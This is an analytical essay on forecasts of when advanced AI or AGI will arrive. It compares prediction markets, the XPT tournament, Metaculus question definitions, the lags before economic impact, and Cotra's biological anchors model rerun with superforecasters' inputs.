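Even a busy market has trouble with distant dates, because a bet ties up the trader's stake until it pays out. Take a contract that pays $1 in T years if AGI has arrived by then, and a trader who puts the probability at p and could earn a return of r a year elsewhere. For this trader the contract is worth only

p / (1 + r)^T

and the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI has not arrived, is worth (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T. With p at 50%, r at 5% and T at 20 years, each is worth about 19 cents. The trader will buy the first contract only at a price below 19 cents. Buying the second for less than 19 cents means that the first has to cost more than 81. At any price in between, a trader who firmly believes that the chance is 50% has no reason to correct the market.

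| Years until payout | Prices that a trader who believes 50% will leave alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 52 cents |
| 5 | 39 to 61 cents |
| 10 | 31 to 69 cents |
| 20 | 19 to 81 cents |

The table assumes that the exchange pays no interest on stakes and that both sides wait for the deadline. In practice, a bet on AGI pays out as soon as AGI arrives, while a bet against it pays out only at the deadline. The wait discourages sceptics more, so prices can stay too high more easily than too low.

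The problem is worst for unlikely events. Suppose a contract on AGI within four years costs 10 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 2%. The trader can buy the opposite side for 90 cents and expect to get back 98 cents, a gain of 9% over four years. That is about 2% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. The price may therefore stay at 10 cents even if most informed people think it is five times too high.

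Another distortion pushes prices down. People who expect AGI to make everybody rich, or to kill everybody, have little use for winnings that arrive with it, so they won't pay much for them. Nobody can tell from a price which of the two distortions is larger.

Traders can sell a contract before it settles, as soon as its price rises. That shortens the wait, but then they are betting on what other traders will think next year. Play money doesn't remove the difficulty. Manifold's currency earns no interest, but a good trader who ties it up in a long contract gives up the profit they could make on questions that settle next month, and that lost profit takes the place of the interest rate r.

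On Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where traders stake real money, the best-known AGI contracts pay if OpenAI announces by a set deadline that it has achieved AGI, without requiring a system to pass any test. Their prices therefore combine the chance that OpenAI builds AGI with the chance that it says so, and a company may have commercial or legal reasons to make that announcement early, late or never. Each contract also gives the probability for only one deadline. Estimating a median date would require contracts for several deadlines, and the prices of the later ones would be the most distorted because traders' money would be tied up for longer.

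### The tournament's four stages

The XPT had a fixed list of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments, including those of members who disagreed. The organisers offered prizes for explanations as well as accuracy so that people would share what they knew.

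Most of the superforecasters and most of the experts did not answer the AI timeline questions. The ranges below arise because some people gave only partial forecasts.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of "advanced AI" | 32 to 34 | 23 to 24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 27 to 32 | 12 to 15 | 5 |

The superforecasters' date of 2060 comes from at most 34 of the 80, and those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI or sure of their views. Every answer counted equally, no matter when the participant last revised it. With nine AI specialists, the median is the fifth-earliest date, so it can shift if one person's answer moves from one side of it to the other.

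The same caution applies to the tournament's measures of agreement. On the Bostrom question, the spread of the superforecasters' forecasts shrank by 42% over the tournament, much as it did on the date question. The spread among the AI specialists grew by 207%, to about three times its original size. There were only five specialists, so one or two of them changing their minds could have caused the increase.

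### Paying for accuracy before the answer is known

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2060 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. A participant's score depends on how close they come to another group's median answer, which the organisers know as soon as the tournament ends.

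Suppose forecasters predict the other group's median probability of AGI by 2100, and each loses points equal to the square of their error in percentage points. If five people in the other group answer 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 95%, their median is 75%. A forecaster who predicted 70% loses 5² = 25 points, and one who predicted 40% loses 35² = 1,225.

The method relies on the truth being the easiest thing for both groups to aim at. A forecaster who has studied the evidence and settled on 70% may expect other careful people with the same evidence to end up near 70% too. If so, 70% is both the forecaster's honest forecast and their best guess of the other group's. More research improves both, so forecasters have a reason to do it even though nobody will check the real answer for decades.

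The argument fails for someone who expects the other group to be wrong. If the forecaster at 40% knows that the others will say 75%, they do best by predicting 75% and earn nothing for believing 40%, even if 40% is correct. This is a serious weakness for AI timelines, because superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. Reciprocal scoring can reward people for understanding the other side's view, but it can't show either side that its own view is mistaken.

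Asking people to predict a group's median may also reward agreement for its own sake. It gives them a reason to learn what the group thinks, and some may then adopt that view themselves. This could explain part of the narrowing among the superforecasters' forecasts, but not all of it, because the AI specialists took part under the same rules and their forecasts moved further apart.

Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, more than twice as many as had given a date for advanced AI. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, with AGI defined as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. A straight line between the superforecasters' tournament forecasts for 2050 and 2100 on the Bostrom question would give about 42% for 2070.

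The definitions differ, so the two figures don't have to match. But some of the survey answers contradict one another even under a single definition. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which includes all the years before 2070. The AI specialists were less consistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. About 26% of the superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

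These inconsistencies may come from haste, since the survey had no prizes and no teammates to catch mistakes. OpenAI also released ChatGPT during the survey, so some participants may have had different information from others. But even people who took the survey seriously may have had no settled view about 2070 and made up a number to suit each question's wording. If so, the tournament's 2060 date is less firm than its four months of preparation suggest, because different wording might have led the same people to a date decades earlier or later.

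## What each question counts as advanced AI

The questions use very different standards for advanced AI. The two Metaculus questions and the XPT question on "advanced AI" each list four tests. The other XPT question depends on Nick Bostrom's opinion. Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) by how much it changes the world and sets no test for it.

### Three lists of four tests

To resolve any of the three test-based questions, a single AI system has to pass everything in its column.

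| | Metaculus weak question | Metaculus general question | XPT "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Two-hour adversarial Turing test |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% average on a broad question-answering dataset, and at least 75% in every subject | High competency at questions from diverse fields |
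| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile among students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level APPS coding problems, first answers only | High competency on interview-level APPS problems |
| Game or physical task | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions | Montezuma's Revenge after 100 hours of play or less |

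In a Turing test, judges talk to a program and to people and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial one, they ask difficult questions chosen to expose the program. The Loebner Prize, now discontinued, was an annual contest of this kind. Its silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The SAT is an American university entrance exam. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game that early game-playing AI failed at, because players have to make a long series of correct moves before they score anything. APPS is a collection of programming problems.

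Metaculus describes the weak question's tests as things a typical college-educated person could easily do. It says only that some people could do the general question's tests. The XPT question is roughly the same as the general question, but with the video game instead of the model car.

The car is the only physical task on any of the lists. It makes the general question's date later, because a system could do most office work and still be unable to handle small parts. In October 2025, the date for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. That test lasts at least two hours, and all the human participants are experts on the ways AI fails. The Metaculus median for the general question was June 2033, about four years later, although the Turing test in that question is probably easier. The general question's other two tests are written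 ones at which AI was already strong, so the car probably accounts for most of the four years. The comparison is rough because 175 people had forecast the Turing test and about 1,800 the general question.

Requiring AI to pass more tests also makes the forecast date later. Suppose AI has an 84% chance of passing each of four tests by 2035. If the chances are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The median date for passing all four is then about 2035, even though the median for each test is earlier. The real effect is smaller, because the same improvements in AI tend to help with every test. Hadshar quotes an XPT team that thought AI might pass the question-answering and coding tests fairly soon, but thought passing all four would be much harder.

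### What AI systems had passed by late 2026

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the weak question's four tests passed, all but the Atari game. He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner one.

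Metaculus had not resolved the question, and all three passes depend on a fairly generous reading of its rules. The Winograd test requires a good score on a robust dataset such as Winogrande, whose designers tried to remove the word patterns that let a program guess correctly without understanding. A good score on the original schemas isn't enough, so GPT-3 may be the wrong system to credit. But newer models are so much better at language that this pass is probably the least doubtful of the three.

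The SAT test requires that a model's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Past papers are widely available online and developers rarely publish what they train on, so a strict judge could disqualify almost every current model, however good it is at mathematics.

The Turing test is the most disputed of the four requirements. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators have said they interpret the Loebner standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges. A program that fools members of the public for a few minutes may not fool someone who knows chatbots' weaknesses.

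The Atari test may not have been passed yet mainly because few people have a reason to run it. Results on other games suggest that the best systems are at least close to passing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, human testers solve essentially all of these environments, and Astra reached 99.9% in a different setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

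Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes Astra finishing an entire three-dimensional puzzle game. The enthusiast who set up the run paused the game whenever the model was processing. Metaculus might allow the pauses, because its time limit applies to hours of play. But the software also gave Astra the player's position, and the weak question permits only information visible on the screen. The run therefore suggests that Montezuma's Revenge is within reach, but it doesn't show that Astra could pass the test as written.

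Less public information is available on the tests in the general and XPT questions. The question-answering dataset is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher on it than XPT participants had expected. The general question requires both a high average and at least 75% in every subject, so a few errors in one subject's answer key could delay the question's resolution.

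No developer appears to have announced a 90% score on the APPS problems under the general question's rules, perhaps because companies now report results on newer coding benchmarks. No one appears to have shown a general-purpose system assembling the model Ferrari or an equivalent, either. Factory robots have presumably done comparable work, but with programs written for one product, and the question requires a system that can follow instructions meant for people.

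### One system, and somebody to test it

Both Metaculus questions require a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe a game while playing it. This was a serious obstacle in 2020, because the easiest way to pass four unrelated tests would have been to combine four specialised programs. It matters less now that one model can handle text, images and code, although the car task would still require the same system to control a robot. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader who bet against that date gave the unified-system rule and Montezuma's Revenge as the reasons.

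An ability can also exist for some time before anyone demonstrates it. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates when general-purpose AI first becomes able to pass each test, and D is the delay before somebody shows that one system can pass all four, then

date of demonstration = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄) + D

Some XPT participants worried about how D would resolve. One team pointed out that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities, so D might have to wait for a much more capable system that had them as by-products. The team added that this system's developers might not bother to prove that it could win an old Atari game. Another team noted that the question might never resolve if researchers took up a different game.

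The Turing test has a similar problem. A judge can identify a commercial chatbot if it responds to a question about making a chemical weapon with a polite safety warning. A company that wanted its chatbot to pass would have to train a version to impersonate a person for two hours, which has little commercial value and might bring bad publicity.

On Metaculus, these testing delays can keep a question open for years without making the correct answer later. The answer is the first date on which somebody publicly described the system and its capabilities, so if a company describes a capable system in 2027 and the question resolves in 2030, the answer is 2027. Nobody has to stage all four tests, because a confident and credible statement from the system's developers is enough to resolve either question. For the general question, a panel of its author and two AI experts can also decide by majority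 vote.

The lists also give earlier dates because every task is short and none requires a system to manage a project for a month, cost less than an employee or be useful to a business. A system could pass all four of the general question's tests and still fail at most jobs. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on this possibility. It resolves "yes" if its creator thinks it would be absurd to call the system that passes AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance of "yes", but only seven people had traded.

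### An expert's opinion and an effect on the world

The XPT question about Bostrom relies on his judgment instead of a fixed set of tests. He can consider everything a system does, including abilities that nobody thought of in 2022, and he doesn't have to wait for anyone to test it on an Atari game. But forecasters have to predict his standard as well as AI progress. He might accept a system that can't build a model car, or require one that does original science.

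The superforecasters seem to have expected a fairly high standard. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, compared with about 32% for advanced AI by that year, interpolating linearly between their 5% and 50% dates. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so those who gave 75% by then must mostly have been thinking about whether AGI will exist rather than whether he will affirm it.

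Developers' opinions about whether a system is AGI are no easier to forecast. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. After the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day see it as the arrival of AGI, but OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

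Cotra's TAI must have an impact that matches the Industrial Revolution's. It can be a collection of programs rather than a unified system, and it doesn't need a robot if software alone changes the economy enough. These looser requirements allow an earlier date, but the required economic impact makes the date later, because businesses have to adopt the technology and output has to respond.

TAI and AGI could arrive in either order, so it is hard to tell which of these influences is stronger. In 2022, Cotra's median and the median on Metaculus's general AI question were both 2040, but she and the Metaculus users did not necessarily expect the same future. If Metaculus users thought TAI would arrive ten years after a system that could pass the question's tests, their date for TAI would have been 2050.

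### The same forecasters on four definitions

The XPT superforecasters provide the best evidence of how much definitions matter, because they gave forecasts for several definitions, some in the tournament and some in a follow-up survey. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, with answers from the 78 superforecasters and 59 experts, 23 of whom specialised in AI. It defined TAI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. Using the previous record excludes a rebound from a depression.

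The table compares the superforecasters' answers for 2070. The first two figures come from straight lines between their published forecasts for other years.

| Event | Where they forecast it | Number of answers | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" that passes four tests | Tournament | 32 to 34 | About 58% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Tournament | 27 to 32 | About 42% |
| AI cheaply replaces all human labour, or an equally profound change | Survey | 78 | 13% |
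| World output more than 15% above its record in some year | Survey | 78 | 3.8% |

Superforecasters sensibly rate passing four tests as the most likely outcome, followed by convincing Bostrom, replacing all labour, and extraordinary economic growth. Depending on the definition, they think advanced AI will probably exist by 2070 or very probably won't.

Part of the fall from 58% to 3.8% may come from a change in who answered rather than from wording. More than half of the superforecasters in the survey had not forecast either of the first two events. If they were more sceptical than those who had, their answers would have lowered the median even if nobody had changed their mind. Hadshar reports results for one question that allows a check on this, because it had the same wording in the tournament and the survey. The question was how likely growth was to pass the 15% threshold by 2100. The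 median was 2.75% among the 34 superforecasters who answered it in the tournament and 3% among the 78 who answered it in the survey.

Adding more superforecasters and removing the prizes hardly changed their answer. This makes wording a better explanation for the rest of the fall, although the check is weak because people who all think something is very unlikely will give similar answers anyway. The experts' answers changed much more. Their median was 16.9% among ten people in the tournament and 10% among 58 in the survey. Among AI specialists, the median fell from 25% to 5% as the number of answers rose from five to 23. For experts, the change in who answered may matter as much as the wording.

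The form of a question also affects the answers. Among superforecasters, 26% gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, while 38% agreed with a statement that it would arise within 50 years, a difference of about nine people. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The statement covered two more years, to the end of 2072, but that is far too little to explain either difference. People may find it easier to agree that AGI is coming than to write down 50%. They may also have had a less demanding idea of AGI in mind when they agreed with the statement than when they gave a probability.

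### How much of the gap comes from wording

In October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the general question. The twelve-year gap is roughly the effect of the general question's harder tests, although the two questions have different sets of forecasters. By 30 October 2025, the medians were October 2027 and June 2033, less than six years apart.

The XPT question is harder than the weak Metaculus question and easier than the general one, so Metaculus users would probably have dated its "advanced AI" between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date was 2060, 32 years after the weak question's. Differences in wording can therefore explain at most about 12 of those years, which leaves at least 20 for disagreements about AI itself.

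The XPT experts' date of 2046 is only six years later than the Metaculus date for the harder general question. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, also expected AI sooner than the superforecasters. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance that an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test by 2030, and a 63% chance by 2050, against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that an AI would pass a list of four tests, including an easier Turing test, by 2035. Samotsvety's question had only one test, and its forecast came after the release of ChatGPT, but these differences seem too small to explain such a large gap between two groups of skilled forecasters.

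How closely forecasters read the question might explain a few years of the 20-year gap between Metaculus users and superforecasters, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Someone who looks only at the title may forecast their own idea of AGI. By March 2023 Metaculus had removed "Artificial General Intelligence" from the weak question's title but kept the same tests. The XPT teams clearly thought about who would bother to run an Atari test, and careful readers might add a few years for that. To add 20 years, they would have to expect systems that could pass all four tests to exist for two decades without anybody demonstrating it, which is hard to believe when developers compete to publicise their results.

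The disagreement with Cotra is larger when the definitions match. Her tenfold speed-up means the economy grows by about 32% a year, whereas the survey required only 15% in a single year. The superforecasters still gave this lower threshold only a 3.8% chance of being met by 2070, while Cotra in 2022 gave TAI a 60% chance by 2050. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because she had somewhat lowered her standard for TAI by then. The dates 2040 and 2060 look much closer than these probabilities because the superforecasters' 2060 is for passing four tests, and they thought an economic transformation was far less likely.

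## Affordable, built, or changing the economy: which event is being dated

Forecasters who agree on a definition of advanced AI may still date different events. A developer first has to be able to afford the computation, and then has to train a working system. The public has to learn what that system can do. After that, businesses have to start using it, and economic growth has to rise enough to show up in the statistics. Each step could take months or decades.

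| Event | Forecasts that date it |
|---|---|
| A developer can afford the computation | Cotra's biological anchors model |
| A developer has a working system | Epoch AI's Direct Approach, the AI Futures Model |
| The public knows what the system can do | Both Metaculus AGI questions, the XPT questions on "advanced AI" and Bostrom |
| AI does a large share of the economy's work | Davidson's takeoff model |
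| Economic growth rises sharply | The XPT survey's TAI question, several Metaculus growth questions |

The crowd and tournament questions belong in the third row because they require the system to be publicly known. The Metaculus question requires one that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and the XPT question required one "trained, tested, and publicly known of", so a system that a company kept secret would satisfy neither. Epoch AI, as quoted by Hadshar, describes the Direct Approach's output as the date when AI reaches human-level performance on a transformative task, which puts it in the second row. But the calculation compares required computation with available computation, much as Cotra's does, so it arguably belongs in the first.

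Davidson's model covers several of these events. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of its results, has separate columns for the year of AGI, the years when automation reaches 20% and 100%, and the time world growth takes to go from 5% to 20%.

Cotra's TAI is the hardest to place. Her definition requires an effect on the world, which would put it in the last row. But she told Filan that a model is transformative if it would double the economy within a couple of years of being dropped into today's world. A system could meet that description before anyone had deployed it. Her forecast gives an even earlier date, when the computation becomes affordable. So a reader who compares "Cotra's date" with a forecast of economic growth could be off by as long as deployment takes.

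The events need not happen in this order, and the most important date for a decision may not be in the table. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* wanted to use Cotra's framework to forecast a "point of no return", after which people could no longer do much to influence how AI turns out. That point could come well before AI changes the economy.

### Cotra's conversion from affordability to TAI

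Cotra thought her model's probabilities were too low for the distant future, because TAI might come by another route, and too high for the near future, because of delays. A developer with enough computation may still face regulation, lack data or training environments, or need time to test the system for robustness. She gave 2025, five years after the report, as an example of a year for which the probability was too high.

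Several specialised models, combined with ordinary hand-written code, might also transform the economy before any single model could. She expected such alternatives to matter more by a date like 2075. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she didn't know which error was larger, and used the forecasting model's output unchanged as a rough estimate.

In symbols, if A is the date when the computation is affordable, L is the delay before TAI follows and B is the date when some other route succeeds, then

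date of TAI = min(A + L, B)

The model gives a 46% chance that the computation is affordable by 2050. With a five-year delay, the computation must be affordable by 2045, which has a chance of about 37% if we interpolate linearly between the model's figures for 2030 and 2050. If there is also an independent 15% chance that another route has succeeded by 2050, the chance of TAI by then is 1 − 0.63 × 0.85, or about 46% again. With a ten-year delay, the other routes would need a 26% chance of success to bring the total back to 46%.

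The two errors won't necessarily cancel. Someone who expects long delays and sees no promising alternative to large models should give a lower probability for 2050 than the model does. Cotra told Filan that the uncertainty from this step was considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty about how much computation training would take.

Hadshar applies the conversion to three dates, treating the model's probability as too high for 2030, about right for 2050 and too low for 2100. The 2030 judgment is debatable because that year was ten years after the report, at the very edge of the range in which Cotra was willing to leave the model's output unadjusted.

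### What a lag does to a comparison

In October 2026 the median forecast for the Metaculus general question was November 2030. That date is for a public system, so comparing it with a compute model's date requires an allowance for the time between being able to afford a system and showing that it works. If a compute model predicted that the computation would be affordable in November 2028, for example, the two-year gap would not by itself make its forecast more aggressive than the crowd's.

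The table applies that allowance to the imaginary model and to the real medians as of 2022, which were 2052 for Cotra's 2020 model, 2040 for the Metaculus general question and 2060 for the XPT superforecasters.

| Lag from affordable to public | Imaginary model against Metaculus in 2026 | Cotra's model against Metaculus in 2022 | Cotra's model against superforecasters in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years earlier | 12 years later | 8 years earlier |
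| 2 years | Same date | 14 years later | 6 years earlier |
| 5 years | 3 years later | 17 years later | 3 years earlier |
| 10 years | 8 years later | 22 years later | 2 years later |

An eight-year lag would close the gap between Cotra's model and the superforecasters' median, but it would widen the gap between the model and Metaculus. In 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected a working, public system twelve years before the date Cotra's model gave for one becoming affordable, so the difference in events can't explain that gap. The crowd must have expected training to be cheaper, budgets to be larger or another approach to succeed.

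A lag near the top of the table seems more plausible for a forecast made in 2020 than for one made now. Several companies already buy about as much computation as they can afford and have large staffs preparing data and training environments. Such a company should be able to use extra computation within a year or two, unless it lacks a necessary idea. Someone who expects that to cause the delay probably also disagrees with the model's estimate of the training requirement.

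### The lags that Metaculus users expect

Metaculus also has questions about what follows AGI. The one with the most forecasters is about the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026, the median forecast from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 8 months to almost ten years.

A user called casens wrote the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* in 2021. Its median fell from 42 months in November 2024 to 30 by July 2025, when about 12% of the probability was on more than 600 months (50 years). Some users evidently think that weak AGI will come soon and superintelligence perhaps never.

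In October 2026, the median date for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the crowd's date for a system that passes the general question's tests. One of those tests is building a model car, and it would be strange for a superintelligence to arrive before an AI that can do that. A bigger mismatch came up years ago in the discussion under *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, where a reader asked how Metaculus could have weak and general AI 11 years apart but superintelligence about 10 months after the first AGI. Someone replied that others had already pointed out this inconsistency.

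The 2026 mismatch may come partly from adding medians. The forecast of the wait has a long tail of late answers, and when quantities are skewed this way, the median of their sum is usually later than the sum of their medians. A rough calculation from the published quartiles, treating the date of weak AGI and the wait as independent, puts the combined median around the end of 2031, which is after the general question's date. If early weak AGI also tends to mean a short wait, the combined median is somewhere between the sum of the medians and the end of 2031. The old gap of about ten years is much harder to explain this way.

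The questions about the economy have far fewer forecasters. Metaculus users expected the world economy to grow 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. At 7.4% the economy doubles in just under ten years, compared with about 25 years now and two and a half under Cotra's definition of TAI. That rate is about half the 15% that the XPT survey required for TAI, so on these numbers AGI would have existed for five years without meeting the survey's test. A single exceptional year could still meet it, since the Metaculus question is about average growth.

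Only 35 people answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024). If all their forecasts are still active, the site's weighting gives the newest seven about half the influence. In June 2025, with 32 forecasters, the median was 9.4% and the upper quartile was 23%. Sixteen months later, with three more forecasters, the upper quartile had halved.

On a question about jobs, 28 forecasters expected 39.7% of the US population to be employed five years after AGI. The share of Americans in the labour force, which includes people looking for work, is now 62%. Forecasts on the same site therefore combine a collapse in employment with fairly modest growth. That could happen if AI replaced office workers quickly while factories and construction held back output. Or different people may have answered the two questions.

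Other Metaculus questions imply quite different lags. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) covers the time from AGI to the first year in which world output rises by 25%. In January 2025, the median forecast from 63 forecasters was 4.0 years. The lower quartile was minus 1.9 years, which means a 25% chance that growth that fast would start at least 1.9 years before AGI.

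But in October 2024 the Metaculus median for the first year of 30% growth was March 2051. The general question's median a few months later was April 2030, which implies a lag of about 21 years instead of four. The difference between 25% and 30% growth can't explain that. The 2051 date is probably the closest to a crowd forecast of TAI in Cotra's sense, because her definition implies growth of about 32% a year. It was 11 years later than the personal median she published in 2022.

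Together these questions show that Metaculus forecasters have no settled view of what happens after AGI. Someone converting a Metaculus AGI date into a date for economic change could use the site's forecasts to justify adding either four years or twenty.

### The AI Futures milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the middle of the sequence, between an AI that is useful to its developer and a superintelligence, into five milestones. Each milestone depends on what the system could do if it were placed in the present day, which keeps the reference point fixed.

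| Milestone | What the system has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Match the output of all the human programmers at a leading AI company working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also choose experiments as well as if every researcher there were as good as the best one |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Also surpass the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
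| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Do those jobs at a level above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

TED-AI is the best match for the Metaculus general question. The first three milestones concern research at an AI company, and a system could reach them and still be poor at law or medicine. The general question requires knowledge of dozens of subjects, and in effect TED-AI does too, because remote jobs cover most kinds of office work.

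TED-AI only loosely matches Metaculus's general AI question. It sets a much higher standard for mental work than the question's exams and coding problems, but unlike the question, it doesn't require a robot. An AI company could also have a TED-AI for months without telling anyone. The Automated Coder date is an even worse match for the Metaculus date, because an Automated Coder only has to do one kind of work.

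A country could have a TED-AI but too few chips to replace most of its office workers. The definition requires the system to be able to do any tenth of the remote jobs using half of the country's AI computing power, but it doesn't have to do all the remote jobs at once.

The gap between the milestones depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project considered a case in which AI has taken over that research and then progresses only by getting better at choosing experiments. Each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last in the median version, but less time than the last in 38% of simulations. Extra computation shortens the gap between automated coding and superintelligence in both cases, but a forecaster could reasonably expect it to be less than a year or more than ten.

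### How long deployment might take

The case for a short lag starts with the fact that a developer can copy a trained model at once, given enough chips to run it, whereas each new person takes decades to train. The simplified version of Cotra's model reaches its median in about 2044, with a training run of roughly 1.5 × 10^32 actual FLOP after accounting for better algorithms. If the run lasts a year, the same chips can then run about 500 million copies of a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second. One developer could therefore run around three times as many copies as the US has workers as soon as training ends.

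Cotra also pictured something close to a virtual worker, which could do a remote employee's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the employee. A business can give such a system an employee's login and tasks, so it has less to reorganise than it did for electricity or computers, and the AI could help with the rest. Some economic models predict enormous growth if automation is complete. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) cites simulations by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%.

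Growth like that depends on automating nearly everything. Another forecast in the same collection assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that they account for 60% of the economy's wages. Multiplying the two gives an 18% gain in output, which the forecast spreads over ten years, or less than 2% a year. Physical work, construction, licensing and customers who want to deal with a person all limit how much cheap cognitive work can add. An analysis by RAND, a US research institute, compares AI that only assists people with AI that can fully replace them. Full replacement adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth on average, which RAND treats as an upper bound because it assumes that companies deploy the AI safely and successfully.

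In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The 69-year gap is better evidence that wording affects answers than that deployment takes seven decades. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that the researchers either hadn't thought carefully about the second question or expected a lasting preference for human workers in some jobs. The second explanation is weaker, because the question was about when occupations could be automated, whether or not employers then automate them.

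*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the lag is long or the effect small. The researchers surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4% a year. They expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half the fall.

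Most of the experts' disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI would improve. Two people who expect a system to pass the tests in the Metaculus general question in 2030 could therefore give dates decades apart for the first year of 15% growth, or one of them might expect it never to happen.

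## What happens when superforecasters' inputs go into the compute models

XPT participants also forecast chip prices, spending on AI training and algorithmic progress, all of which Ajeya Cotra had to project for her biological anchors model. In July 2023 Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the model's results with the superforecasters' numbers in place of hers. The chance that a developer can afford to train a transformative model by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%.

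### Three questions for five inputs

No XPT question matched an input of Cotra's model exactly, so Hadshar inferred the inputs from three related questions. Participants forecast the lowest price of a gigaFLOPS (a billion FLOP per second) on a widely used processor, and the computing cost of the largest AI experiment, for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also forecast how much less computation it would take to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, by the end of 2024 and 2030. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

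For chips and spending, Hadshar took the model's starting values from the 2024 answers and the growth rates from the change between the 2024 and 2050 answers. Hadshar based the algorithmic rate on the 2024 and 2030 answers and applied it all the way to 2100.

She left all of Cotra's other inputs unchanged. The most important was the training requirement distribution, which she kept because the XPT had no question about how much computation TAI would take. She also kept Cotra's spending cap of 1% of GDP, 3% GDP growth rate and ceiling on FLOP per dollar.

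| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range, from late TAI to early TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.5 to 2.6 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1bn (2025) | $35m (2024) | $10m to $70m |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 11.2 to 6.7 |
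| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 to 1.5 |

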